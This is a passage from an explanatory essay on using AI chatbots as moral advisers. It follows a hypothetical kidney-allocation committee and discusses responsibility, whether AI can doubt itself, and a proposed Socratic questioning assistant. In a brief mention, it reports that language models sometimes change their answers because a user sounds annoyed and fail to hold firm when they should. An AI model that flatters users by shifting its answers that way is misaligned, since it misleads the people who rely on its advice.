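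People also defer to the law, often without thinking it is right. Arthur might accept a rule he disliked because the public had voted for it, it applied to everyone, and he could challenge it in court. Nobody has voted for a chatbot's answers, and it may give a different answer to staff at another hospital. Its answer may also depend on how the question is phrased, and if officials applied a law that way, the law would soon lose its authority.

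A committee that follows a chatbot's advice is still responsible for its decision. If Arthur asks why he did not get the kidney, "the chatbot recommended Carla" is not an adequate explanation, since the committee chose to ask the chatbot and to follow it. The company that built the chatbot may share the blame if it exaggerated what the product could do. But the committee's members will find it harder to take responsibility if they are like the participants who believed that the advice had not affected them.

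### An adviser that cannot doubt itself

A friend who gives bad advice can regret it and reconsider. Dörfler and Cuthbert (2024), in *Dubito Ergo Sum*, a conference paper that they posted online again in 2025, argue that AI cannot do this. They adapt Descartes's famous argument that he must exist because he thinks. Their version has two premises:

1. Only a being that can doubt itself can be a moral agent.
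2. AI cannot doubt itself.

It follows that AI cannot be a moral agent. The argument is valid, so it depends on whether the premises are true.

The first premise is more plausible if it means that moral agents must be able to doubt themselves. It is too strong if it means that they actually do, since Piso had no doubts when he ordered three executions, and Seneca still blamed him. Piso could have asked whether his anger had misled him, which is part of why he was to blame.

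Whether AI can doubt depends on what doubt is. *Moral Agency in Silico* (2024) claims that language models can reflect on themselves and adjust their moral views in response to new information. It judges them by what they do, not by whether they have inner experiences, and acknowledges that it tested few models on few dilemmas. A model can write "I may be wrong" and then change its answer, but it may do so because the user sounds annoyed, which does not necessarily involve doubt.

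One possible test is whether a model becomes less sure when it has good reason to and stays firm otherwise. It should reconsider if the committee discovers that Arthur's district refers patients three years late, but not if somebody swaps the labels on the options. Many of the models in these studies did not stay firm when they should have. This is evidence against those models, but it does not show that no AI could pass, since some newer ones did better with more reasoning.

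Dörfler and Cuthbert would probably not consider passing such a test enough. They think real self-doubt also requires understanding and knowledge grounded in the senses, which they believe AI lacks. Their second premise therefore depends on a position in a much larger dispute about minds, and someone who thinks machines can understand has no reason to accept it.

They also want AI to recognise its limits and ask people for help. A machine that did this reliably would have at least a practical substitute for doubt. An adviser can also be useful without being a moral agent, as a good book on ethics is. If their argument succeeds, it mainly means that the committee remains fully responsible for its decisions when it consults a chatbot.

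### An assistant that asks questions

In 2020, Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed an assistant that would give no verdicts. They named it after Socrates, the Greek philosopher who questioned people until they noticed the problems in their own opinions. Lara and Deckers worried that users of Giubilini and Savulescu's artificial moral advisor would have little reason to examine their principles after entering them.

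Their assistant would supply facts, ask users to clarify vague terms, point out faulty reasoning, and warn them about biases that might affect their judgement. Users would have to make the decision themselves, though the assistant could suggest how to carry it out. If a committee member said that Carla should get the kidney because it was only fair, the assistant might ask what she meant by fair, and whether she would say the same if Arthur were 33 and Carla 58.

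This answers much of Hills's worry, because a member who has replied to such questions can explain her decision to Arthur. It also makes a chatbot's inconsistency less dangerous. Two members might both learn something from different questions, but opposite verdicts could not both be good advice.

But questions can steer people too. An assistant that asks who will look after Carla's children, but never asks what six years of dialysis have been like for Arthur, favours Carla even if it doesn't recommend her. Someone has to decide which questions it should ask. People can also answer every question consistently and still hold cruel opinions, which is why Giubilini and Savulescu wanted moral filters.

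Lara and Deckers described their assistant but did not test it. In the kidney interviews, a few participants changed their minds while explaining their choices, which is some indirect evidence that questions can help. A trial could give some people verdicts and others only questions, then ask everyone to judge new cases alone. If the people who had answered questions contradicted themselves less and gave better explanations, that would support Lara and Deckers, but the trial could not show whether those people chose the right patient.
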